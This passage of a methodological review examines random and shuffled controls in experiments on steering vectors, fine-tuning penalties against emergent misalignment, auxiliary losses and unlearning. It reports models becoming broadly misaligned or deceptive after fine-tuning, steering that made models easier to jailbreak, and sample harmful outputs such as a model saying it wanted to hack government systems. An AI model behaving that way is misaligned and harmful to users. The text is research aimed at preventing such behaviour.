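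Multiple-choice tests can also miss real effects. The study applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 models and had three language models grade the resulting free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in the free text by 1.11 points on the graders' scale. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not clearly increase actual refusals. The graders' scores agreed closely with human scores on 180 responses.

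### Reliability and side effects

A steering vector can outperform random vectors on average even if its effect differs widely between questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested CAA on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but its effect varied between examples and it was unreliable for many datasets. It was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

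The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build a vector. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. So a vector that beats all its random controls may still be one of many that would work.

Gains also often shrink on new material. *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested them on the other subject. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in nine of those 14. In the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of the gain remained on the other subject.

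Researchers need random controls for side effects as much as for benefits. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to make four models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. The steered models remained fairly safe when asked openly for something harmful, but they became easier to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Llama 8B had a safety score of 0.55 on jailbreak prompts before steering, and the five methods lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.30, even though all of them were set up to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

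Random vectors can also weaken refusals, so the loss of safety might come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from a direction shared by willingness to answer harmless requests and vulnerability to jailbreaks. On a harder set of harmless requests, one method lowered Llama 8B's compliance rate from 0.43 to 0.22, yet jailbreak safety still fell from 0.55 to 0.36. This supports the disturbance explanation, because a vector that simply made the model more compliant should not do both. Testing random vectors that disturb the model equally would show how much of the loss comes from the steering direction.

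### Would a prompt do as well?

Someone who just wants a model to behave differently could write an instruction instead of steering it, so prompting is a more important baseline for them than random vectors. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

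A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that got zero on any of them scored zero overall. For each concept, each steering method used whichever of 14 strengths scored best on half of the instructions, and the final scores came from the other half.

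| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three methods | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained with examples | 0.543 |
| Difference of means, the calculation behind CAA | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest without tuning its strength, using one prompt per concept written by another language model. Its lead over the best steering method was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 against 0.698.

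The benchmark also includes something close to a structureless control. One of its weaker methods, linear artificial tomography, pairs activations at random and takes the main direction along which the pairs differ, without comparing examples that contain the concept with examples that lack it. It scored 0.127, about half the score of the difference of means. Because this direction still comes from the model's own activations on relevant text, it should be harder to beat than an isotropic random direction.

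A steering vector can outperform thousands of random directions and still do worse than a one-sentence prompt. The comparison with random directions helps show whether the vector is related to the concept, and the comparison with a prompt helps show whether steering is worth the trouble. *AXBENCH* also favours prompting somewhat, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a named concept. Goyal and Daumé object that the benchmark's goal is to insert a concept even where it makes no sense, whereas practical steering needs to change one property and preserve the others.

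Wu and colleagues point out that users can get around prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, which is one reason to want an alternative. The refusal results suggest that steering doesn't automatically prevent jailbreaks, and that some vectors make the problem worse.

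## Fine-tuning penalties on activations compared with random penalties

Researchers can also use steering directions during fine-tuning. They restrain or push the model's activations as it trains, then remove the intervention and test the model without it. They want the model to learn its new task without picking up unwanted traits. Most of these methods target emergent misalignment. Each random direction needs its own training run, so researchers draw far fewer of them than they do for steering.

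### Penalising, projecting out and adding

Let a be the amount by which fine-tuning has moved the activations along some direction v, so that a = 0 in the original model. There are three main ways to interfere with a:

- A penalty adds a term such as λ·a² to the loss. The model can still move along v, but it pays for doing so.
- Projecting out deletes the component along v at certain layers every time the model processes text. Later layers never receive it, and no learning signal flows back through it.
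- Adding puts a constant push c·v into the activations during training. A negative c subtracts the direction instead.

Adding has a counterintuitive effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose v represents malice, and the error on the bad examples is (a − 2)², where a is the activation along v, so they fit best at a = 2.

| During training | What the model learns | a in the test, with nothing added or removed |
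|---|---|---|
| No intervention | a = 2 | 2 |
| Penalty with λ = 3 | The minimum of (a − 2)² + 3a² | 0.5 |
| Projecting out v | Nothing about a, which no longer affects the loss | 0 |
| Adding 1.5 | a + 1.5 = 2 | 0.5 |
| Subtracting 1.5 | a − 1.5 = 2 | 3.5 |

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. The researcher adds a malice vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model doesn't have to learn malice to fit the training examples. Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, because the model then has to learn extra malice to fit the same examples.

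If v is random, the bad examples have no preferred value along it, so a constant push along v teaches the model at most a small offset in an irrelevant direction. This is a simplification, because in real networks the same behaviour can also depend on directions that the intervention does not change.

### A one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise 20 latents of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. To find the latents, they first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. They then narrowed down the autoencoder's roughly 131,000 latents in three stages:

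1. On 44 test prompts, they compared the latents' average activations in the original and misaligned models, and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of these latents, looking for ones that could both make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one. This left about 80.
3. They measured how much each remaining latent could achieve before more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the best 20.

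Let z be a latent's activation in the model during fine-tuning and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original, on the same token. The penalty for a latent that rises with misalignment is

max(0, z − z₀)²

and for one that falls it is max(0, z₀ − z)². The total is the sum over the 20 latents, averaged over the tokens of the training answers and multiplied by a strength λ. If a rising latent had an activation of 0.2 in the original model, an activation of 0.5 costs 0.09 and one of 0.1 costs nothing. The penalty is one-sided because it restricts only movement towards misalignment.

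Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to 29 new prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher value. Training only the layers up to the penalised one avoided most of this incoherence, and misalignment then fell from 38% to 3%. The latents found with financial advice also worked for other training data. Penalising them at λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, while the models gave the intended bad advice only 4% less often.

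Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three variations of the penalty. Penalizing 20 latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary did not reduce misalignment. Penalizing the 20 latents with the largest changes in activation, without the steering tests, partially reduced it. Keeping the chosen latents but shuffling which ones counted as rising and which as falling made the reduction substantially weaker.

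### Did the random latents exert any penalty?

The penalty on random latents may have been close to zero, in which case the result is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. A sparse autoencoder leaves almost all of its latents at zero on any given token, and a latent that is at zero in both models adds nothing to the penalty, however large λ is.

The random latents may rarely have been active. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma used 160 of their 73,728 latents at a time. If the Llama autoencoder is about as sparse, a set of 20 random latents contains an active one on average once every 23 tokens. Even then, the penalty applies only if fine-tuning moves that latent in the penalized direction. The chosen latents, by contrast, had all passed a test for large changes in activation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not report how often the random latents were active or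 how many random sets they tried.

The random control may therefore have been almost the same as training with no penalty. This could also explain why its result differs from Bach and Tran's finding that a penalty on randomly chosen tokens improved safety. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at every step, and fine-tuning shifts most of these scores, so their random penalty always had changes to penalize.

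We can't check this from the size of the penalty at the end of training. In the real runs the penalty also stayed close to zero, because the model learned to avoid it. What matters is how large the penalty would have become if nothing had resisted it, and researchers can measure that in an ordinary fine-tuning run. An activity-matched control would then work like this:

1. Fine-tune once without a penalty, and record for every latent how large its penalty term would have been in each direction.
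2. For each of the 20 chosen latents, draw a random one with a similar value, leaving out any that passed the steering tests.
3. Penalise each random latent in the direction in which it actually moved.
4. Repeat with several sets, at the same λ.

If these latents also cut misalignment from 40% to about 21% at λ = 1,000, then restraining any active part of the model would be enough to produce the benefit. If they didn't reduce misalignment, the case for the chosen latents would be much stronger.

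The closest existing substitute for a random penalty is the variant that penalizes the latents with the largest changes in activation. These latents changed more than the chosen ones did, at least on the 44 prompts, so the penalty should have had large changes to suppress. It still reduced misalignment much less than the full method, which suggests that the steering tests identified something that the size of the changes alone doesn't explain. The partial reduction is harder to interpret because it could come from restraining fine-tuning in general, or from some latents that do contribute to misalignment, since the chosen 20 came from the same list of large changes.

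Shuffling the signs keeps the same latents but is a weaker control than it seems. If a latent rises during fine-tuning and the penalty applies only when it falls, the penalty has no effect. Shuffling therefore disables the penalty on up to half of the latents on average. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied the number of latents from 1 to 20 and found that misalignment fell sharply only with about 13 or more. A set with roughly ten working penalties would therefore be expected to do poorly, whatever the other ten were doing. They interpret the result as evidence that the direction of movement matters, which is true, but mostly because a one-sided penalty can't resist movement in the other direction.

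### When misalignment returns

The penalty also became less effective with longer training. After two passes through the financial data at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, although the penalty was still near zero. Training had evidently produced misalignment in a way that the penalty did not measure.

This route also went through layer 20. Misalignment disappeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced that layer's activations with the original model's during answer generation. They searched again and found 20 new latents with about 60% of the first set's steering effect. Adding new latents to the penalty, for a total of 100, lowered misalignment at every stage of longer training but did not stop it from returning.

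A method that only delayed misalignment would look effective after one pass through the training data but not after two. General slowing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models learned to give bad financial advice at close to the usual rate. But results from a single pass can't show whether a penalty prevents misalignment or makes the model reach it by a slower route, so both the penalised model and its random control need the second pass.

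### Projecting out a persona

In Nadaf's experiment, the blocked directions came from the model before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one careful. Differences in its activations between the two cases gave up to four directions at each of three layers. Projecting these out during training on reckless financial advice eliminated the misalignment. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%, compared with 27.7% with no projection.

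Nadaf acknowledges that this control was a single random draw and that it did not match how much the model uses the persona subspace. We can estimate this mismatch from a check Nadaf made beforehand. Along at least one persona direction, the activations' typical component was 5% or more of their usual length, compared with about 1% along a random direction.

Projecting out the persona also removed the narrow behaviour, which is a bigger problem. The fine-tuned model behaved recklessly on 90.2% of questions about its own subject, compared with 89.4% when the random subspace was projected out and 0.0% when the persona was. A model that had not been fine-tuned would also score about zero on both reckless advice and broad misalignment, so on these two measures projecting out the persona had the same effect as not fine-tuning.

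Nadaf points out that the two measures aren't independent, because both depend on the same alignment score. Anything that makes all answers look better will lower both. For the same reason, a harmless fine-tune that kept 100% of its task under the projection is no evidence that the method spares useful learning. It would help to test whether the model can still portray a bad character on request, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

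The persona directions overlap with the direction for the model's normal assistant character (a cosine of 0.565), but this doesn't explain the result, because misalignment was still 0.0% in another version of the experiment that removed the overlap first. After a second pass through the data, misalignment was only 0.024% with the projection, compared with 25.3% without it. The projection may therefore be harder to get around than the BLOCK-EM penalty, although training put less pressure on the model to get around it, since the model never learned the narrow behaviour.

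The result also depended on where Nadaf intervened. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% in the corresponding unrestricted run. A different restriction on the weights, built from the updates of models that had already become misaligned, lowered a log-probability measure of misalignment by 0.541. An equally large random restriction lowered it by 0.149 (28% as much), so random restrictions can have an effect even in the same model.

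### Concept ablation and its random control

Casademunt and colleagues introduced a similar projection in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for unwanted concepts among principal components or autoencoder latents, project them out during training and test the model without the projection. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, this reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold. That result alone doesn't show how much an arbitrary projection would have reduced it.

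Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a version with a random control. They took the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers and projected out that single direction in the late layers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. The table gives the percentage of 800 answers that were misaligned in each of three training runs.

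| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 4.75 | 5.12 | 5.50 | 5.1 |
| Random direction projected out | 4.38 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 5.0 |
| Persona direction projected out | 1.62 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.2 |

By this comparison, almost all of the reduction is content-specific. The two projected models also learned similar amounts. Insecure code made up 8.0% of one model's code and 10.4% of the other's, though the paper's text and one of its figure captions conflict on which is which. Because the amounts are similar, this result is better evidence than Nadaf's larger effect that a projection can remove broad misalignment and leave the narrow skill.

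Drake and Eberstadt gave the random direction the same length as the persona direction, but a projection removes the whole component along a direction, whatever the vector's length. Matching lengths therefore doesn't control for how much of the activations lies along each direction, and more may lie along the persona direction.

### Steering away made things worse

Drake and Eberstadt also tried subtracting a persona direction during training. They trained all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice, removed the steering before the test, and compared the results with those from a random vector of equal length. Each figure is the average percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs, except for the range in the last column.

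| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 |

Misalignment rose in every run, so the effect was specific but in the wrong direction. The invented example predicts the same result for subtraction. Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as the mirror image of preventative steering, with the model moving further towards the persona to compensate for the push.

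The persona direction changed misalignment by more than a random direction did, and the difference was reliable, which shows that the direction is related to the behaviour. But the comparison with no steering shows that using it this way is harmful. A test of only whether the method had a larger effect than its random control would have counted this result as a success.

In the larger model, random vectors lowered misalignment in all three runs, from 22.1% to 17.8%, from 18.1% to 10.6% and from 17.3% to 7.8%, an average reduction of 37%. Steering away raised misalignment by 9.2 points compared with using no vector, and by 16.4 points compared with the random control. The random vectors might have slowed the learning of medical advice or made the models more robust to disturbance, but we can't tell without a measure of how well each model learned its medical task.

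A random direction has no good or bad end, so adding one and subtracting one are the same experiment. The random control for steering away from the persona is therefore also a control for preventative steering, which steers towards it. If adding a random direction can remove a third of the misalignment, part of the benefit of preventative steering might not depend on the persona vector.

A random vector would probably reproduce only a small part of preventative steering's benefit. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, adding an "evil" vector during training on medical advice lowered misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B from 19.75% to 0.17%, far more than any of the random vectors did. But that study used LoRA and a different strength, and neither its main comparison nor BLOCK-EM's comparison with preventative steering includes a random vector. Anyone who has already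 set up preventative steering could run the missing control by replacing the steering vector with a random one.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a persona direction helps with some training data and backfires with other data. In their account, a model learning insecure code with LoRA uses the persona as a shortcut, so blocking it helps. When the training data is bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, they see the persona as part of a more widely distributed solution, so pushing against it makes the model compensate.

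The experiments don't distinguish this account from a simpler one, in which the results differ because the successful intervention was a projection and the harmful one was a subtraction. The interventions also differed in the layers used and in whether training changed all the weights. Nadaf's projection eliminated the misalignment caused by training on reckless financial advice and on dangerous sports advice. Both kinds of advice are openly harmful, which counts against blaming the data. Projecting out the persona during the same full training on medical advice would be a direct test. If misalignment fell, the problem would be the subtraction.

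### Penalties that don't know what is bad

Besides a random version of the penalty, another useful control is a general penalty that requires no knowledge of misalignment, such as one on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's. This penalty discourages all changes to the predictions, good or bad. If it works as well as the penalty on activations, there is no need to find a persona vector or screen thousands of latents.

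The KL penalty carries some information about good behavior, because the original model is already well behaved. On a training example that contains bad advice, staying close to that model means giving good advice. A feature-distance penalty applies the same idea to activations. LDIFS, the version in *In-Training Defenses*, sums the squared changes in activations at every fifth layer.

That study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages the results over the four datasets. The second column shows emergent misalignment, and the third shows the share of bad answers on the subject of the training data, where the model was supposed to learn to give them.

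| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the misalignment without using any information about personas. A paper that compared a new persona-based penalty only against unpenalized training could therefore report a 90% reduction that a standard penalty would also have achieved.

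LDIFS had no effect on either measure. This doesn't show that restraining activations in general is useless, because the penalty didn't affect learning of the main task and may just have been too weak. The random latents in BLOCK-EM have the same problem, since we can't learn much from a control's failure unless it restrained something.

### Comparing at equal learning

The KL penalty and preventative steering also prevented some of the intended learning. This matters because a model that learns less from bad examples will usually become less misaligned, as Schreiber and Goldstein showed with early stopping, and a model trained with a learning rate of zero would not develop emergent misalignment at all.

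One of Nadaf's weight experiments kept only the part of each update that lay along the persona directions. Misalignment fell from 26.7% to 11.5%, but reckless advice on the trained subject also fell, from 80.1% to 50.7%. A shorter training run might have produced the same two drops.

The averages in the table can also be misleading. Preventative steering has a better average than the KL penalty on both measures, but its lead in learning comes entirely from insecure code. On legal advice, it left 1.0% of general answers misaligned, against 2.2% with the KL penalty, but the model also learned less of the fine-tuning task, giving bad legal answers 3.9% of the time, against 8.7%. The medical and security data show the same pattern. We can't tell from these numbers whether the persona vector was better at preventing misalignment or just stronger.

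Researchers can train models with each method at several strengths, plot misalignment against learning, and compare the methods at points where the models have learned the same amount. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this for BLOCK-EM, the KL penalty, and preventative steering, averaging results over six subjects. BLOCK-EM produced less misalignment at comparable levels of learning. This comparison supports BLOCK-EM more strongly than the comparison with its random control does, because the KL penalty clearly restrained the model. The same plot should include random versions of a penalty, with their strengths varied over the same range.

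It is less obvious how to measure learning when the task is to give bad advice. A general alignment score is a poor choice, for the reason Nadaf gives. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead had language models grade only how incorrect the financial advice was, not whether it was harmful in general, and also reported the training loss.

Harmless tasks avoid the conflict, but which method does better depends on the task. *In-Training Defenses* trained models on algebra problems with the meanings of the arithmetic symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of the problems in the three altered versions, and preventative steering did about as well. With the KL penalty, the model solved at most 1%, the same as without training. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the KL penalty did better than steering. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% with ordinary training and to 88% with a KL penalty,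 but adding the evil vector at the strength used in the other experiments lowered it to 38%.

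## Auxiliary losses, added data and prompts with their content removed

An auxiliary loss gives the model a second task to learn, whereas a penalty limits a change that fine-tuning would otherwise make. The content of an auxiliary loss is therefore in its targets, the answers that the second task counts as correct. The customer-service model mentioned earlier also had to predict whether a reviewer would flag each of its replies. If its replies improve, it may have learned from the reviewers' judgements, or it may have benefited from having any second task.

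### Emptying the targets

The usual control is to shuffle the targets, so that each reply gets a reviewer's verdict on some other reply. If reviewers flag 10% of replies, 10% of the shuffled targets are still flags, and the loss stays on the same scale. Shuffling removes only the link between a reply and its verdict, so the best the model can do is predict a 10% chance of a flag for every reply. How often the researcher shuffles matters, because a large model can memorise a fixed shuffle over several passes through the data but can't memorise one that changes at every step.

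Another option is to draw random targets from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the originals. For a yes/no target, this is nearly the same as permuting. The two differ for a target made of many numbers, such as another model's activations, because a permuted target is still a real set of activations and independent noise is not.

The most drastic control keeps only the size of the gradient, the change the auxiliary loss would make to the weights. At each step, the researcher replaces the gradient with a random vector of the same length. This matches the size of each step but not how far the weights end up from where they started. After 10,000 random steps of length one, they are only about 100 units away, while the same number of steps in a single direction would carry them 10,000 units. A real auxiliary loss can therefore beat this control just by moving the weights in a consistent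 direction, whether or not its targets are meaningful.

### Two tests with shuffled targets

Both tests come from general machine learning, not alignment research. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (Lin, 2026) trained gates that save computation in a language model with 157.5 million parameters. In each of the last four layers, a gate sends half the tokens through the full network and the rest through a substitute that needs less computation. One type of gate first predicts a short summary of what each path would do to a token, and an auxiliary loss compares the prediction with the real outcome. In the control, the loss compared each token's predictions with another token's outcomes.

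| Gate | Other auxiliary losses | Best validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, real targets | On | 5.0614 |
| Predictor, shuffled targets | On | 5.0644 |
| Predictor, loss removed | On | 5.0735 |
| Simple gate without a predictor | On | 5.0636 |
| Predictor, real targets | Off | 5.0597 |
| Simple gate without a predictor | Off | 5.0589 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. Removing the predictive loss worsened the result by 0.0121, while shuffling its targets worsened it by only 0.0030, so the shuffled version kept 75% of the gain. Without the loss, the predictions for the two paths became almost identical, and the gate chose tokens more or less at random. Shuffled targets were enough to keep the two predictions distinct.

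But this means the 75% comes from a comparison with a broken gate. The simple gate has no predictor that could collapse, and compared with it, the real targets gain 0.0022 while the shuffled ones lose 0.0008. Whether meaningless targets look useful here depends on the baseline.

The other auxiliary losses in the table trained the gate to estimate how much each token would gain from the full network. Both gates did better without them, and the predictor's advantage disappeared. Lin did not test shuffled targets in that setting and lists the experiment as future work. The simple gate with the fewest extra objectives had the lowest loss in the table, which a shuffled control alone would not have shown.

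Real targets look better than shuffled ones in Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Turn-taking Dynamics for Intent Recognition in Multi-party Conversations*. Their models classify what a speaker wants in a group conversation. As a second task, they predict turn-transition entropy, which is low when a few exchanges between speakers dominate and high when the order of speakers is hard to predict. The control shuffles the entropy values across training examples. Scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the intents and over five runs. The last column combines the paper's scores for real targets with its reported differences.

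| Dataset and model | No second task | Real targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPGT, BERT | 88.81 | 92.80 | 83.96 |
| MPGT, RoBERTa | 86.32 | 88.43 | 82.90 |
| MPGT, DeBERTa | 80.73 | 84.56 | 84.15 |
| MIntRec2.0, BERT | 55.07 | 55.87 | 55.17 |
| MIntRec2.0, RoBERTa | 55.96 | 56.92 | 56.63 |
| MIntRec2.0, DeBERTa | 55.88 | 56.53 | 54.38 |

Shuffled targets did worse than real ones in all six cases. Compared with a baseline trained without a second task, they did worse in three cases and better in the other three. The paper reports that BERT and RoBERTa with shuffled targets fell below this baseline on both datasets, but its figures show this only for MPGT. For DeBERTa on MPGT, shuffled targets kept 89% of the gain from real ones. MPGT has only 29 dialogues, which may be why its results vary so much.

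The shuffled target also doesn't get the same weight in training as the real one. Castillo-López and colleagues multiply the two losses instead of adding them, as L = L₁^(1−λ) · L₂^λ. In the derivative, each task's gradient is divided by its own loss. A shuffled target keeps its loss high, so its gradient is weighted differently from a real target's even when λ is the same.

They also trained models on the entropy task alone and found that the real values were much easier to predict than shuffled ones. This shows that models can learn the target, but not that learning it causes the improvement on intents. Entropy also rises with the number of speakers (a correlation of 0.89 on MIntRec2.0), so a model could be learning to count speakers. Dividing the entropy by the number of speakers lowered the correlation to 0.24 and improved the score in five of the six cases, which is evidence against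 that explanation. Shuffling entropy only among conversations with the same number of speakers would test it more directly.

### When an unrelated task helps

Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, work out when a second task can help even though it doesn't change the best solution. A "student" network learns from the noisy answers of a "teacher" network with the same structure. It sees a new example at every step, so each update contains some noise and the student's weights keep fluctuating around the teacher's. The remaining error is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the noise.

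Both tasks use the same hidden units and combine them with different output weights. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of output weights, β the weight of the second loss (the main one has weight 1), and ε₀ the error without a second task. For a linear network,

ε = ε₀ · (1 − ρ² · β(1 − β)/(1 + β)).

If the tasks are identical (ρ = 1), the second one supplies another noisy answer to the same question, and averaging the two reduces the noise. It also makes the updates larger, which increases the jitter. The error is lowest at a weight of β = √2 − 1, about 0.41, where it is 17% lower than with no second task. At β = 2 it is 67% higher. If ρ = 0, the second task makes no difference at any weight.

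In nonlinear networks, an uncorrelated task can still help. Suppose a network has two hidden units with an S-shaped response, and the main task adds their outputs while the second task subtracts them, so that ρ = 0. Solving the equations of Milanesio and colleagues for β = 0.2 gives an error about 5% below ε₀. The main task depends strongly on one joint movement of the hidden units and only weakly on the other. Training on the main task alone leaves the same jitter in both, because the weak movement is pulled back towards the solution less strongly but also receives less noise. The second task depends mainly on the weak movement. It adds a pull proportional to β = 0.2 but noise variance proportional to only β² = 0.04, so the weak movement jitters less.

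Such a task is unrelated only in its output weights. Its answers still come from the same teacher, so they carry information about the hidden units, which shuffled targets don't. The best response to shuffled targets is to ignore the input, and until the second output learns to do that, its updates disturb the shared units. On this theory, a gain from shuffled targets shouldn't come from a steadier final solution, but it might come from an easier start. Some of the networks that got stuck when trained on the main task alone escaped when given a second task, although this part of the analysis is preliminary and used real targets.

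### Auxiliary losses in alignment

In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023, a strong model is trained on the predictions of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The confidence loss adds the strong model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no, as a second target, so that its answers can differ from the weak model's.

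In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this loss modestly improved GPT-2 models' ability to judge which of two responses was more harmless. Their main comparison did not include a random or shuffled version of the loss.

Shuffling the rounded predictions would be a poor control. Suppose the two targets have equal weight, the weak model puts the chance of "yes" at 0.9, and half of the strong model's rounded predictions are "yes". With shuffled predictions, the loss is lowest when the strong model predicts ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.7. The control makes the model less confident, whereas the real loss is meant to make it more confident, so the real loss could beat the control even if the strong model's own predictions were uninformative. Rounding the weak model's predictions would be a more informative control, because the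 targets would be just as firm but would come from the supervisor.

Yao and colleagues ran something close to this for another purpose. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the strong model copies the weak model's probabilities. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the two models and is lowest when the strong model puts everything on the answer its supervisor prefers. Without any confidence loss, it equalled or beat the ordinary version in 10 of 12 comparisons. Firmness alone may therefore account for part of the benefit of the confidence loss. (It is not the whole story of reversed losses, since reverse KL divergence doesn't reward firmness in this way and won all 12 of its comparisons.)

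*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) uses a different kind of loss to reduce deception. Training reduces the distance between the model's activations on a prompt about itself and on a matching prompt about somebody else. The study trained each of three models with five random seeds and tested every resulting checkpoint on 250 examples of a scenario that invites deception.

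Shuffling the pairs would not remove the self-other contrast from this loss, because every shuffled pair would still contain one prompt about the self and one about another. A structureless control could use pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as two strangers' names, and train until the distance has shrunk by the same amount. Deceiving someone requires keeping track of who knows and wants what. A model that confuses any two similar prompts might fail at that and so look more honest.

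Latent adversarial training finds the perturbation to a model's activations that most makes it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The structureless control uses a random perturbation instead, which also saves the computation needed for the search. As with steering, the random perturbation should match the real one in KL divergence as well as length.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) aims to remove dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, by training the model so that its activations on texts about the subject move towards one fixed random vector. A second loss term keeps its activations on ordinary texts where they were. The vector is already random, so replacing it with noise would change nothing. The choice of texts determines what the model should unlearn, so a suitable control applies the same training to an equally large set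 of texts about something harmless, such as cookery. If the model then also fails questions about weapons, RMU is damaging it in general.

The original version draws each coordinate of the random vector between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so all coordinates are positive. The average product of two such numbers is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75. Repeating the experiment with a new vector therefore tests a similar direction. Drawing coordinates from a normal distribution would show whether the results depend on the component these vectors share.

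### Harmless data with the same prompts

Training data can have a structureless copy too. Studies of emergent misalignment need one because fine-tuning on anything might loosen a model's safety training. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues fine-tunes eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, such as wrong legal advice. For 12 of these it has a control with the same prompts and good answers. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and expresses each change as a share of the possible increase:

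Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is bad. The harmful datasets averaged 0.233. The controls averaged −0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.063. So fine-tuning on the controls, which covered the same subjects in the same format, did not produce misalignment and on average slightly reduced it.

Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is the only control that doesn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, and Domingues and colleagues treat the result as possibly confounded. The different prompts can't fully explain it, since the other seven models trained on the same secure code without this effect. Ministral was the most easily misaligned model in the benchmark and lost 6.7 percentage points of capability on average when trained on the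 harmful datasets. With one training run per dataset, the outlier could also be due to chance.

Training on good answers also changes how deceptive the model is, though. The controls lowered deception by 0.114 while the harmful data raised it by 0.429, so about a fifth of the 0.543 gap comes from the controls' improvement. Good answers are probably also closer to what the model would have written anyway, and if so, they change it less. The benchmark matches the prompts and training settings, but not how much each dataset changes the model.

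### Odd but harmless answers

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) used data that was odd but not harmful, made up of 200 ordinary questions with correct answers on a scatological theme. For example, the assistant replies "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. A separate AI model checked the answers and found nothing harmful.

After training on them, GPT-4.1 nano occasionally gave harmful answers to the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment. For example, it said it wanted to hack into government systems, or encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on the same questions with normal answers gave harmful answers less often. Such answers were rare, and Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, said that benign fine-tuning alone can produce 1–2% misalignment on these questions.

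Bostock pointed out that the two models received different doses of training. The loss started at about 6 nats (a unit of prediction error) on the scatological answers and about 3 on the normal ones. Both ended near 1, so by this measure training changed the scatological model about two and a half times as much.

*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) tests even stranger data by rewriting the same answers in mystical language, so that a farmer spreading manure becomes "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started higher, at about 7 nats, but the trained model did not become misaligned to the same degree. This counts against the idea that any sufficiently strange data causes misalignment.

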